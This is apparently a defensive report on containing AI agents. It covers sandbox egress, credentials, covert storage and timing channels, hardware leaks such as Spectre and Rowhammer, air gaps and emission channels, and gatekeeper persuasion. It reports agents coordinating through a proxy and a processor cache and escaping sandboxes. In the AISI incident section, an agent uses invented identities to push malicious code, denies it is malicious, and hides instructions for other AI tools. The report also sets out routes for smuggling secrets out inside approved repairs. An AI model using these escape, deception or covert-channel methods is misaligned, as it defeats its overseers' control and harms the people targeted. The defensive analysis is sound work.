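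For routine repairs, the preloaded image is the best default. A proxy makes sense for an agent that can exploit only obvious mistakes, provided the company limits the proxy's own connections. An open connection suits work like searching the web for documentation, ideally in a separate run that holds no private code or passwords. If an agent can find zero-days, the company should accept the delays and use the image.

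### Credentials, shared state and updates

The agent has to prove to the code-hosting site that it may submit a repair. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) compares three ways to do this. Putting an ordinary access key in the sandbox is the simplest and least secure, because anything that reads the key can use it. Giving the agent a proof of identity, which it exchanges for a very short-lived key, limits the damage, but many services don't accept such proofs. The third way, which Cloudflare sells, has a proxy add the key after the request has left the sandbox, so the agent never sees it.

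The third option, a proxy that holds the keys, is the safest, but it is one more permitted service to defend, and the agent can still use it to request anything the keys allow. Each key should therefore allow as little as possible. A key that can only propose changes to one project can't be used to delete customer data, whoever holds it. Giving each run its own key also lets the operator cancel one key without stopping the other runs, and see which run did what. If a key expires at the end of a one-hour run, a thief can use it for at most an hour, compared with up to 2,160 hours for a key that lasts 90 days.

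Shared state is anything that one run can write and a later or parallel run can read, which makes it a storage channel in Lampson's sense. Temporary files, stored downloads and an agent's long-term memory all qualify. So does the proxy at OpenAI, and Green describes how the agents used it as a message board and divided up their work. Separate sandboxes do not prevent this if they connect to the same server. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) run three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes and let them communicate through a chat server in a fourth. This protects the host but does not limit what the agents can tell each other.

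The remedy is to start each run from a clean image and discard everything at the end except the finished repair. This no longer takes much time. One system in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research* returns a sandbox to an earlier state in a few milliseconds by saving only what has changed. *Sandlock* can show the operator a run's file changes before keeping or discarding them. Someone should still read the repair, because a later agent may read it and follow any instructions in it.

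The host's kernel, the virtual machine monitor, the proxy and the program that runs the agent all need updates. That last program is easy to forget, and it can have flaws too. At the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, contestants demonstrated flaws in three leading coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor. Trail of Bits warns against operating systems that favour stability and receive fixes late. Once a fix is public, a capable agent can work out the flaw it corrects and attack any machine that has not installed it. According to Green, OpenAI rebuilt its proxy server in early July after the agents had crashed it, but did not fix a flaw in the server's kernel that had been public for weeks.

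### What a mathematical proof can cover

Patches fix only known flaws. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The best example for confinement is seL4. The seL4 white paper describes it as both a microkernel, which minimizes the code that runs with full privileges, and a hypervisor, which can run ordinary operating systems in virtual machines.

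Three proofs matter most here. The correctness proof shows that the kernel's code does only what the specification allows, which rules out common flaws such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the other two, which concern security, among its publications. One shows that a program cannot change data without the right to do so, and the other shows that information cannot flow between programs in ways the policy forbids.

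Few systems have such proofs because they take so much work. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a talk about seL4, puts the proof of correctness at 170,000 lines and 11 person-years, for a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines. Common hypervisors rely on hundreds of thousands of lines, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. At the same rate, proving 300,000 lines correct would take 330 person-years. seL4 reduces the problem by giving each virtual machine its own monitor. The monitors are unproven, but an agent that takes one over is still inside the boundary that the kernel enforces.

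A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may not capture everything the program should do. The blog Microkerneldude illustrates this with a program that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification asks only for a list of the right length in ascending order, a program that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on meets it without sorting anything. Requiring every number in the result to come from the original list isn't enough either, because a program could turn 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2.

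The seL4 proofs also depend on conditions outside the code they cover. The processor has to behave as its manual describes, and devices that can write directly to memory must not bypass the kernel. The proofs apply only to certain processors and settings, so an operator who turns on an unverified option loses the guarantee. The proofs also don't show that the operator chose sensible permissions. If the company gives the agent's virtual machine access to the network card, seL4 will allow that access. seL4 would not have protected OpenAI's proxy either, because the models reached it through a permitted connection.

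The proof about information flow does not describe how long operations take, so it does not rule out timing channels. These are Lampson's covert channels, in which one program affects the machine's speed and another detects the change. Engadget reports that agents testing OpenAI's new environment communicated this way through the processor's cache, its small store of recently used data. A proof that rules out such messages would need a model of the processor's timing, and manufacturers rarely publish enough detail to build one.

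### Which defences researchers have evaluated

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research*, from July 2026, sorts 39 papers on the security of coding agents into 17 categories. One researcher wrote it, and checked each paper's title, authors and main claim against its abstract but did not repeat any experiments. *Airlock* and *Tracekit Box* appeared later. The table gives results that each defence's developers reported.

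| Defence | Papers | Example of a reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 5 | One design added less than 30% overhead on most queries; another stopped every high-risk command in its own test |
| Permissions | 6 | Under a strict policy, attackers' success fell from 74.6% to 0% |
| Checking that a file or page has not changed before acting on it | 2 | The share of runs with this flaw fell from 12% to 8% |
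| Comparing actions with normal behaviour | 1 | Stopped 94.3% of successful attacks that hid instructions in text the agent read, and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs |
| Egress control | 1 | Greatly reduced attackers' success in hundreds of simulated attacks |

Researchers have tested most kinds of defence, but nearly always against attacks they chose themselves. None of the papers on isolation or permissions tests both against the same attacks, so they don't show whether the company should spend its next month on a stronger virtual machine or on finer permissions. None of them used the bypasses that defeated so many denylists either, although the review describes this test as easy and obvious. Only one paper covers egress control, even though that is the part of the boundary that failed at OpenAI.

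Some failures get past all these defences because the agent uses a permission it has been granted. In one study, removing a sentence about the authorised scope from the prompt raised the rate at which Claude Code took unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. None of the papers on permissions addresses this problem. A written scope is easy to add and evidently helps, but it is safer to return to the first step and remove permissions the task doesn't need.

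The papers on permissions also assume that whoever wrote the rules made no mistakes. None measures how often people grant too many permissions by accident or because they are rushed. The fragile denylists suggest this is common, and the Claude models' attacks on three organisations began with a configuration mistake.

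## Securing the hardware and its surroundings

The seL4 proofs hold only if the processor behaves as its manual describes, and every other kind of software isolation depends on the same condition. A virtual machine protects the host's data only if the processor stops one program from reading another's memory, and a value in memory stays the same until a program with permission changes it. But programs that share a processor can learn something about each other's data, and programs that share memory chips can sometimes corrupt each other's data. An agent that exploits either fault can get past a sandbox whose code has no flaws.

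### Leaks through a shared processor

A modern processor predicts what a program will do next, starts on that work early, and throws the results away if the prediction was wrong. The discarded work still leaves traces, for example in the processor's cache, and another program can detect them by timing its own operations. This class of leak, called Spectre, lets a program read secrets, such as a key in the host's memory, but not change them.

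In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape, a Spectre attack that works from inside a virtual machine. OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that the attack read the host's memory at 32 bytes a second and recovered a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes. At that rate, reading a typical 32-byte (256-bit) key would take one second, so nearly all of the time probably went to finding it. The attack affected older Intel processors and every generation of AMD's Zen line. According to the researchers' summary, reproduced by Openwall (2025), the part of the Zen processors that predicts which instructions come next could not distinguish the host from the virtual machine.

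The fix is to clear the record of past guesses when control passes from the virtual machine back to the host's software. Linux distributions have released patches that do this, and Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* reports that they typically slow the system by about 1%. The security company Kaspersky considers a real attack on modern servers unlikely, partly because newer processors can encrypt secrets in memory.

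Each patch closes one leak, usually after someone has published it. Preventing early work would be a more general fix, but *Design high-confidence computers using trusted instructional set architecture and emulators* (2025) notes that this slows the processor significantly. Operators therefore also try to make leaks harder to exploit. Cloudflare runs thousands of customers' programs in a single process, where they share one address space. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes how the company gives these programs a clock that advances only when they exchange data with something outside, and restarts its machines every day. The paper investigates whether a program could still read a clock on another computer. An agent with tight egress rules can reach fewer such clocks, but it can run almost any program, so a coarse clock is a weaker defence against it than against Cloudflare's small,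 single-threaded programs.

### Errors in shared memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in tightly packed rows. If a program activates one row often enough, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. This fault, called Rowhammer, has worsened as manufacturers have packed the cells closer together, according to *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026). It can do more damage than Spectre because it changes data. If the flipped bits are in the tables that record which program may use which memory, the attacker may gain control of the whole machine. *The AGI Containment Problem* cites a case in which researchers corrupted memory from inside a JavaScript interpreter, which is supposed to keep programs away from the hardware.

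Error-correcting memory is the usual remedy. A toy version would store a 0 as 0000 and a 1 as 1111:

- After one flip, 0000 becomes 0001. The nearest valid pattern is 0000, so the memory repairs the error.
- After two flips, it becomes 0011, halfway between the valid patterns. The memory can report the error but not repair it.
- After three flips, it becomes 0111. The memory "repairs" this to 1111, which is wrong, and the program carries on with bad data.

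Real memory uses a more compact code with similar limits. This error correction was enough to stop the first Rowhammer attacks on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, because those attacks produced few flips. The earliest, in 2025, caused 16 flips per gigabyte. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards with error correction switched off. The tested parts of memory had 387 cases of two flips in the same protected block and two cases of three.

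With error correction on, one of the cards, the A6000, had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error disabled the card until someone reset it. The researchers also showed that an ordinary program could gain full control of the host in less than two minutes, after about four days of preparation. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack defeated error correction on all four cards, but the researchers could test only the A6000 with error correction on, because the other three belonged to a cloud provider that did not offer the setting.

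Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the cards they tested that use HBM, the stacked memory in most data-centre AI chips, so their results don't show that a frontier developer's cluster is vulnerable. On the affected cards, though, they found that error correction alone is a poor defence. Nvidia recommends combining it with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, and monitoring the error counts. A jump in corrected errors may reveal an attack in progress, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. OSG (2026), a security advisory for research computing sites, warns that updating the driver does not fully fix the problem.

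Stronger error correction would help, but the current kind already takes 6.25% of these cards' memory and up to 10% of their speed. The DDR5 standard for main memory includes a newer defence that counts how often programs activate each row. Lin and colleagues expect such counting to work against their attack too, but it has to be built into the chips.

The company whose agent fixes bugs can take the simpler step of leaving the GPU out of the sandbox. The agent's language model needs GPUs, but the commands it runs usually don't, and an attacker would use those commands to hammer the memory. An agent that trains other models does need a GPU and should have one to itself. For either agent, securing the software still comes first. The Next Web points out that OpenAI's models didn't need a hardware flaw to break out in July, and neither did Kimi K3, a Chinese model that escaped its sandbox at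 the UK AI Security Institute in August.

### Separate machines and partitioned ones

Putting the agent on its own physical computer deals with both faults, provided the computer holds nobody else's data. An agent that takes over such a machine still has to get past the network rules outside it. The drawback is idle capacity, since one server can otherwise hold many sandboxes. Cloud companies sell shared GPU time by the hour, and The Next Web expects that giving each customer a separate GPU would make that time even more expensive.

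Partitioning a shared machine is cheaper than giving each sandbox its own. The operator can reserve processor cores and regions of memory for each sandbox and leave unused guard rows around sensitive data. But guard rows take up memory and slow the machine, and *SLasH-DSA* (2025) notes that some Rowhammer attacks can reach past them. A sensible compromise is to let runs of the same project share a machine and keep the passwords, the logs and the program that enforces the rules on another.

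*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes building the separation between an AI system and its supervisor into the processor. The AI system's code would run on some cores, and the hypervisor that supervises it would run on others with their own caches and memory. No wire would connect the AI's cores to the supervisor's memory, so a flaw in the access rules could not expose that memory. The supervisor could pause the AI's cores, inspect their memory, erase leftover traces and cut their power. Every request to a GPU, disk or network would go through the supervisor, which would make the machine easier to monitor but probably slower. Operators can't adopt the design today because it needs purpose-built processors, but a second computer gives most of the same separation.

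### What an air gap leaves in place

OpenAI's models and the Claude models reached other organisations through permitted network services. An air gap removes this route by leaving the agent no cable or radio connection to such services, so it can't attack a package proxy or look up an address. But people still have to maintain the machine, bring in data and take out results. *The AGI Containment Problem* warns that developers may create connections of their own to get around technical problems.

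A machine that holds an AI agent also needs security updates, even if it is air-gapped. In a post on Nvidia's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a company with GPUs in a customer's air-gapped network asked whether it had to fix a flaw that an attacker could exploit only from the machine itself. The question is reasonable if the network has no untrusted programs, but an AI agent is a potential attacker already on the machine, so its operator should install the fix.

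The updates usually arrive on removable media, and a drive that brings updates in and takes results out is a storage channel in both directions. The channel is also very fast, since a one-terabyte drive that leaves once a week can carry an average of about 13 million bits a second. Operators can reduce the danger by using separate media for each direction, wiping or destroying them afterwards, and checking their contents on another isolated computer.

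The power supply also crosses the gap. The Next Web reported in July that a cloud customer using only a rented GPU could disturb the power grid, which would affect things beyond the boundary even if no information left. The machine also gives off heat, light, sound and radio waves. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues listed turning ordinary components into radios among the extreme strategies futurists had imagined. *xLED* (2017) describes something close to this, a 2014 demonstration called AirHopper that used a computer's video card to send data to a nearby mobile phone.

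### Measured rates and their conditions

*LED-it-GO* (2017) lists the highest rates researchers had reported for such channels and adds its own result for the disk-activity light. The last two columns of the table show how long each channel would take to send a 40-character password and one terabyte of model weights if it ran at that rate without interruption.

| Carrier | Highest reported rate | Receiver | Password | Weights |
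|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk activity light | 4,000 bits a second | Light sensor with a clear view | 0.08 seconds | 63 years |
| Radio waves from a video card | 480 bits a second | Phone within about 5–10 metres | 0.7 seconds | 530 years |
| Fan noise | 900 bits an hour | Microphone nearby | 21 minutes | 1 million years |
| Heat | 8 bits an hour | Computer within 40 centimetres | 40 hours | 114 million years |

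These rates are best cases. *xLED* gives 15 to 4,000 bits a second for the disk light, and heat sometimes carried only one bit an hour. The figures are about a decade old, so newer methods may be faster.

The experiments generally began with malicious software already on the isolated computer, as in the scenario that *COVID-bit* (2022) describes. For ordinary malware, getting there is much of the difficulty. An AI agent starts inside, but it still needs a receiver, and a phone or camera won't decode the signal unless an accomplice or other malicious software has prepared it. An agent in a virtual machine may also have little control over the computer's lights and fans. Even if a message got out, the agent would often get no reply. *BitWhisper* (2015) notes that several earlier channels could only send data out, though its own heat channel worked both ways between neighbouring computers. An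 unaided escape by such a channel is therefore unlikely, and a leak to someone who wants the data is more plausible.

### Why slow channels protect weights but not passwords

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so leaking it through a channel that carries one bit a second would take about 250,000 years. A 40-character password at eight bits per character is only 320 bits, which would take five minutes and 20 seconds. If the operator slowed the channel to a thousandth of that rate, the password would still leak in less than four days.

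Limiting bandwidth therefore protects weights far better than it protects short secrets such as keys. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* observes that weights are also too large for anyone to memorise or read out over the telephone. A short secret needs a different defence, such as expiring quickly. If a 320-bit key expires after an hour, a channel has to carry at least one bit every 11 seconds to leak it in time. Heat is too slow for that, but fan noise is fast enough, so it is safer to keep the key on another machine altogether.

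The approved output may leak more than any of these emissions. A 4,000-character repair contains 32,000 bits, and if the agent can freely choose 1% of them without spoiling the repair, it can hide the whole password in a single repair. Shielding the room would not prevent this, because a person takes the repair out of the room and uses it.

### One-way links, fewer components and a power switch

A one-way data link, or data diode, lets information travel in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of a glass fibre and a sensor at the other, with no equipment for sending anything back. If the link points inwards, operators can deliver packages and updates, but the agent can't upload anything through it. If it points outwards, the agent's logs can go to a computer that the agent can't browse or query, although a malicious log entry could still attack the program that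 reads it.

The sender on a one-way link never learns whether the data arrived. Ordinary downloads depend on replies, so the operator needs special software that sends everything with enough repetition to make up for errors. An agent behind an inward link also can't ask for a missing package. Adding an outward link would let it ask, but if the computers outside respond automatically, the two links together amount to an ordinary connection.

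Removing radios, microphones, speakers and cameras from a server that doesn't need them is cheap. According to *ODINI* (2018), ultrasonic methods stop working without speakers or microphones. But *Fansmitter* (2016) showed that a computer can send data with its fan instead of speakers, and *ODINI* used magnetic fields to send data out of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Every computer needs cooling and electricity, so the operator should also keep away devices that could receive these signals. Banning phones and covering indicator lights costs little, but full shielding is expensive and, according to *The AGI Containment Problem*, used mainly by the military.

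A physical power switch works whatever the software is doing, provided its controls run on wiring the agent cannot reach. Mickens and colleagues suggest a graded response, in which the operators can first restrict the AI's inputs and outputs, then block them all but leave the power on so that they can examine its memory. If this fails, machinery can disconnect the network cables, and the last resort is to destroy the hardware, for example by flooding the data centre. If the hypervisor detects an unexpected fault in itself, it goes offline without waiting for a decision.

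Cutting the power loses unsaved work and any evidence in memory, and on a shared machine it also stops everyone else's jobs. It can't retrieve anything that has already left the machine, or remove a copy hidden in firmware. For this reason, *The AGI Containment Problem* asks for hardware that operators can restore to a pristine state after each test, and says the AI should never have access that would let it rewrite firmware.

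### How far air gaps are practical in 2026

Whether an air gap is practical depends on what the model is doing. A model that serves customers over the internet can't have one. Training a frontier model takes a large cluster, with engineers adjusting the run and technicians replacing parts. Cutting such a cluster off from the internet, as OpenAI has done for its most advanced training, is a big improvement, but it is not an air gap if engineers can reach the cluster from computers that are online. Testing is much easier to air-gap, because a one-terabyte model fits on a few servers, which a developer can put in a locked room with a copy of the test environment.

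The first version of the SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, contains 43 controls and aims to protect against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staff because these need years of planning. Over 50 people are contributing, including decision-makers from AI laboratories, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, one of the leaders of the task force behind the standard said the aim was to give American laboratories the option of this protection within three years, so no laboratory has to adopt it.

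The American standards agency NIST published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, on 27 July and invited comments until 25 September. The draft analyses threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, and gives basic recommendations. The agenda for a NIST workshop in July (NIST, 2026) lists talks on SL5, on a RAND standard for the less demanding third level, and on a framework for a future data-centre standard.

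Much of this work, like RAND's levels, started from concern about theft. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), for example, bases its threat model on the value concentrated in weights, algorithms and training data. A developer that wants to confine an agent, not just guard its weights, can get more in 2026 from running its riskiest tests in a small air-gapped laboratory that contains no live credentials and where staff carefully check every file that leaves.

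## Securing the people who can open the boundary

The boundary of an air-gapped laboratory includes the staff who check files and carry them out, the technicians who maintain its machines, and the managers who can authorize the system's release. At the company whose agent fixes bugs, an engineer accepts the repairs, an administrator edits the list of approved websites, and a manager can give the agent more access. All three are gatekeepers, people who talk to a confined system or can open its boundary.

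AI safety researchers have worried most about the system persuading a gatekeeper to let it out. The oldest evidence on this risk comes from a game.

### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who believed they could keep a superhuman AI in a box simply by refusing to let it out. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat, with the doubter as gatekeeper, and to pay the doubter a small sum if he held out. After two games he wrote down a set of rules:

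- The players talk for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper can't walk away.
- The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Accepting a blueprint for a machine that would obviously free it doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper decides alone, without consulting friends or a committee.
- The AI player controls the story. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed.
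- The players publish the result but keep the conversation secret unless both agree to reveal it.

In 2013, Tuxedage, a member of the online forum LessWrong, began playing the game with two changes. The gatekeeper had to reply to the AI's arguments and couldn't do anything else while playing. The table lists the reported games in which Yudkowsky or Tuxedage played the AI. The details of Yudkowsky's three later games come from *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article that quotes his own account of them.

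| AI player | Gatekeeper | Money that depended on the result | Did the gatekeeper release the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2002 | Nathan Russell | $10 | Yes |
| Yudkowsky, July 2002 | David McFadzean | $20 | Yes |
| Yudkowsky, three later games | Not named | Much larger sums | Once in three games |
| Tuxedage, January 2013 | Leotal | Not reported | No |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | SoundLogic | $40 | Yes |
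| Tuxedage, 2013 | Alexei | $750 | No |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | Anonymous | $750 | No |
| Tuxedage, a later game | Anonymous | Not reported | Yes |

Nobody knows how many games other people have played, so five releases in ten games can't be treated as a success rate. Tuxedage wrote in 2013 that, despite many attempts, he knew of nobody except Yudkowsky and himself who had won as the AI. Players also choose which games to write up. *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game too uninteresting to summarise. The AI won in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, but the two players lived together and had not announced the game beforehand.

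The amount of money at stake may have affected the results. The AI players won all three games with $40 or less at stake but only one of the five played for large sums, and the gatekeeper who lost that one later wrote that he had meant to be indifferent to the money. A gatekeeper with a strong reason to refuse is probably harder to persuade, although people who bet hundreds of dollars that they won't give in may already be unusually stubborn.

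Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that sceptics could not read them and decide that they would have resisted. His concern is reasonable, because an AI player would have tried something different on a different gatekeeper. Before playing SoundLogic, Tuxedage studied his opponent's opinions and prepared 30 to 40 approaches, from logical argument to emotional blackmail, expecting to have time for seven or eight. But secrecy also prevents anyone from training gatekeepers on the transcripts or checking whether the gatekeepers who lost gave in to something a real AI could use. One of them might have released the AI because he thought the result would make people take the danger more seriously. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

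Even so, they are enough to refute the claim that anyone who has resolved to say no will keep saying it. SoundLogic lost after putting his chance of losing at between 1% and 10%. Alexei won, but Tuxedage quotes him as concluding that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate one's chance of being persuaded. An operator should therefore give little weight to a gatekeeper's own confidence.

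The rules also make the game a poor model of a laboratory. Real gatekeepers can end the conversation, take a day to decide and ask a colleague. In the comments on Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, the gatekeeper who had given in, apparently SoundLogic, wrote that after a fair bit of thought he no longer agreed with his decision. But a real AI may know far more than a human player, and it can win by getting someone to accept the blueprint.

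### AI against debate champions and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion on a much larger scale, with 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three of their four experiments, volunteers rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with those of volunteers who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

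| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 |
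| AI | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 |

In the fourth experiment, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and a persuader who made more inaccurate claims hardly seemed less honest to the volunteers.

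The 13 points don't measure a gatekeeper's chance of giving in. The volunteers were moving a slider on a policy question, whereas a gatekeeper would have to break a rule she knows, for a system she has reason to distrust. Nobody told the volunteers whether they were talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues coached only the persuaders, so the study doesn't show whether training helps anyone resist. Knowing the subject helped slightly. The AI lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed volunteers and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

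Having something at stake may not protect people much either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter an earlier experiment in which people taking a quiz could earn a bonus for correct answers, and AI still persuaded them more effectively than humans did. A gatekeeper may also talk to the same system every day for months. The study doesn't show what effect that would have, but its follow-up suggests that the effect of a single conversation fades. Among volunteers who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

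### False identities in a cyber test

In July 2026, AI agents sought out people who, unlike the volunteers, had not agreed to a conversation. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs in which AISI set seven models to attack simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond their task and targeted real people or organisations.

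Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These are not reliable rates, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The actions are still escapes, even though they went through a connection that AISI had opened and, as AISI stresses, no agent broke out of its sandbox.

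In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project that it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, the agent wrote to both maintainers under invented names, and when an outsider warned publicly that the code was malicious, it denied this. It then used a second invented identity to vouch for the code, timing the message to look independent. A maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

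One refusal is weak evidence of how often people would refuse, and AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases. A trained gatekeeper would have the advantage over the maintainer of knowing that she was dealing with an AI that might lie. But the maintainer's exchange was public, so a stranger could raise the alarm, and a gatekeeper alone at a terminal can't count on that.

The agent's beliefs make it difficult to judge how hard it was trying to deceive real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent thought the website was probably genuine but seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. This should not reassure a gatekeeper much, because an agent that believes she is part of a test may put the same pressure on her.

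### Who can open the boundary

The simplest protection is to require at least two people to approve releasing the system or widening its access. If each of two approvers has a 10% chance of giving in, and they decide independently, the chance that both give in is 1%. If the same argument would persuade both, or the first to give in persuades the second, the chance stays close to 10%. The main drawback is delay when one approver is away. To avoid this, a team may start sharing keys, which would let one person act alone again.

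*AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, after the AISI incident, cybersecurity specialists warned about approval that rests on one person's judgement. Requiring a second approver helps only if that person is real, and the agent invented a reviewer and left a fake automated notice of approval for its change. Approvers should therefore know each other, preferably meet in person, and record their decisions somewhere the AI can't write. But any member of staff should be able to close the boundary alone.

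A waiting period between approval and release is easy to add. It gives approvers time to change their minds, as the gatekeeper in Tuxedage's game did, and to hear from people who never talked to the system. Nobody has measured how long it should be. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion fades over months, but that doesn't show it fades over a weekend. A waiting period also doesn't help if the system can keep talking to the approvers while they wait.

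Another measure is to separate the people who talk to the system from those who can release it. The testers hold no keys and the key holders never read the system's messages, so the AI has to persuade a tester to persuade a key holder. The drawback is that key holders decide on second-hand information. They can limit this by agreeing beforehand which test results would justify a release, and then relying on those results instead of the testers' arguments.

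Separation fails if a persuaded tester becomes the system's advocate, since her colleagues trust her more than they trust the AI. It also fails if someone has access that nobody thought about. Yudkowsky points out that where security is lax, a real AI might only have to persuade a night janitor with a mobile phone. Technicians who repair the machines should therefore not see the system's output, and should work in pairs if they do see it.

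Rotating the staff gives the system less time to study any one of them or build a relationship. Tuxedage's preparation shows why this could matter, and the Mythos 5 agent also researched the maintainers before approaching them. But rotation leaves staff with less experience of the system, and someone who has worked with it for months is more likely to notice when its behaviour changes. Rotation is also pointless if the system remembers earlier staff or can read their notes.

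When one person can release the system alone, rotating gatekeepers can increase the risk of escape. If ten gatekeepers take turns and each has a 5% chance of giving in during her turn, the chance that at least one gives in is about 40%. An operator should therefore require two people to approve a release before it starts rotating staff.

### What the staff read

A fixed output format leaves a system no room to argue. The bug-fixing agent could return a form containing only the file name, the lines to change and the test results. This is less restrictive than the shuffled yes-or-no answers of heavy containment, and the agent stays useful. But the engineer loses the explanation of why the fix works, which she may need to judge the repair.

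Hackenburg and colleagues provide the best evidence for limiting an AI's messages. Making the messages shorter and slower removed the AI's lead over the best human persuaders, but the restricted AI still did about as well as the coached debaters, who moved people by nearly ten points. Even an agent that can only submit code can put messages to the reader in comments and names, which it chooses freely. Software can strip out the comments and replace the names before anyone reads the code, although this makes the code harder to follow.

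Operators can also limit the topics an AI system may discuss. An agent that repairs code has no need to discuss its own release, the engineer's family or whether she thinks her employer is fair. The restriction interferes little with routine work but would greatly hamper safety testing, where someone has to ask the system about its goals, so those conversations can be left to testers who cannot open the boundary.

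A topic limit does not stop a system from misleading people about a permitted topic. If the system may discuss code, for example, it can still falsely say that a piece of code is safe. The volunteers in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were poor at noticing false claims, and an engineer reading about an unfamiliar part of a program may be no better. The permitted topics should therefore be ones on which staff can check the answers themselves, for instance by running a test.

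### Outputs that people run

The coding agent may never need to ask for its release. If an engineer accepts its repair, the company's servers will run the code outside the sandbox, with permissions the agent never had. The same can happen if she copies a command from the agent's answer into her own terminal or follows its advice on configuring the firewall. Yudkowsky's rules don't count this kind of help as a win for the AI, but a real agent could use it to escape while everyone involved believed the boundary was still closed.

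The remedy is to check each output before anyone uses it. A second engineer can read the repair before seeing the agent's explanation, then run it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords. In the AISI case, a member of the public similarly opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment. The engineers should also reject anything they can't read, such as a ready-built program without its source code, and ask for small repairs that each do one thing.

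If the agent produces 100 repairs a day and each takes 20 minutes to review properly, the company needs more than 33 hours of review a day, the full working time of about four people. The company will be tempted to skim, or to claim it is accepting fewer repairs when it isn't. It would do better to focus review on the code where a mistake would matter most, such as code that handles passwords, network connections or the sandbox itself, and to let the agent produce no more than people can review.

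Using another AI as the reviewer is cheaper, but it gives the agent a new target. The Mythos 5 agent hid instructions for other people's AI coding tools to carry out. An AI reviewer can still catch mistakes that a tired engineer would miss, so adding one makes sense if it can't approve anything by itself and has no access worth stealing. Human reviewers fail too, especially when a dangerous flaw looks like an ordinary slip. After the outsider's warning, the Mythos 5 agent claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake while replacing the old malicious code with new malicious code, according to iTnews. Reviewers should therefore check a corrected version from the beginning and stop the agent after a second suspicious "accident".

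### Releases that need no persuasion

The failures documented so far in 2026 have resulted more from ordinary mistakes than from AI systems persuading people. Nobody persuaded Anthropic or its contractor to leave the internet connection open during Claude's capture-the-flag exercises. A gatekeeper trained to resist manipulation would not have noticed anything wrong, because there was no request to refuse.

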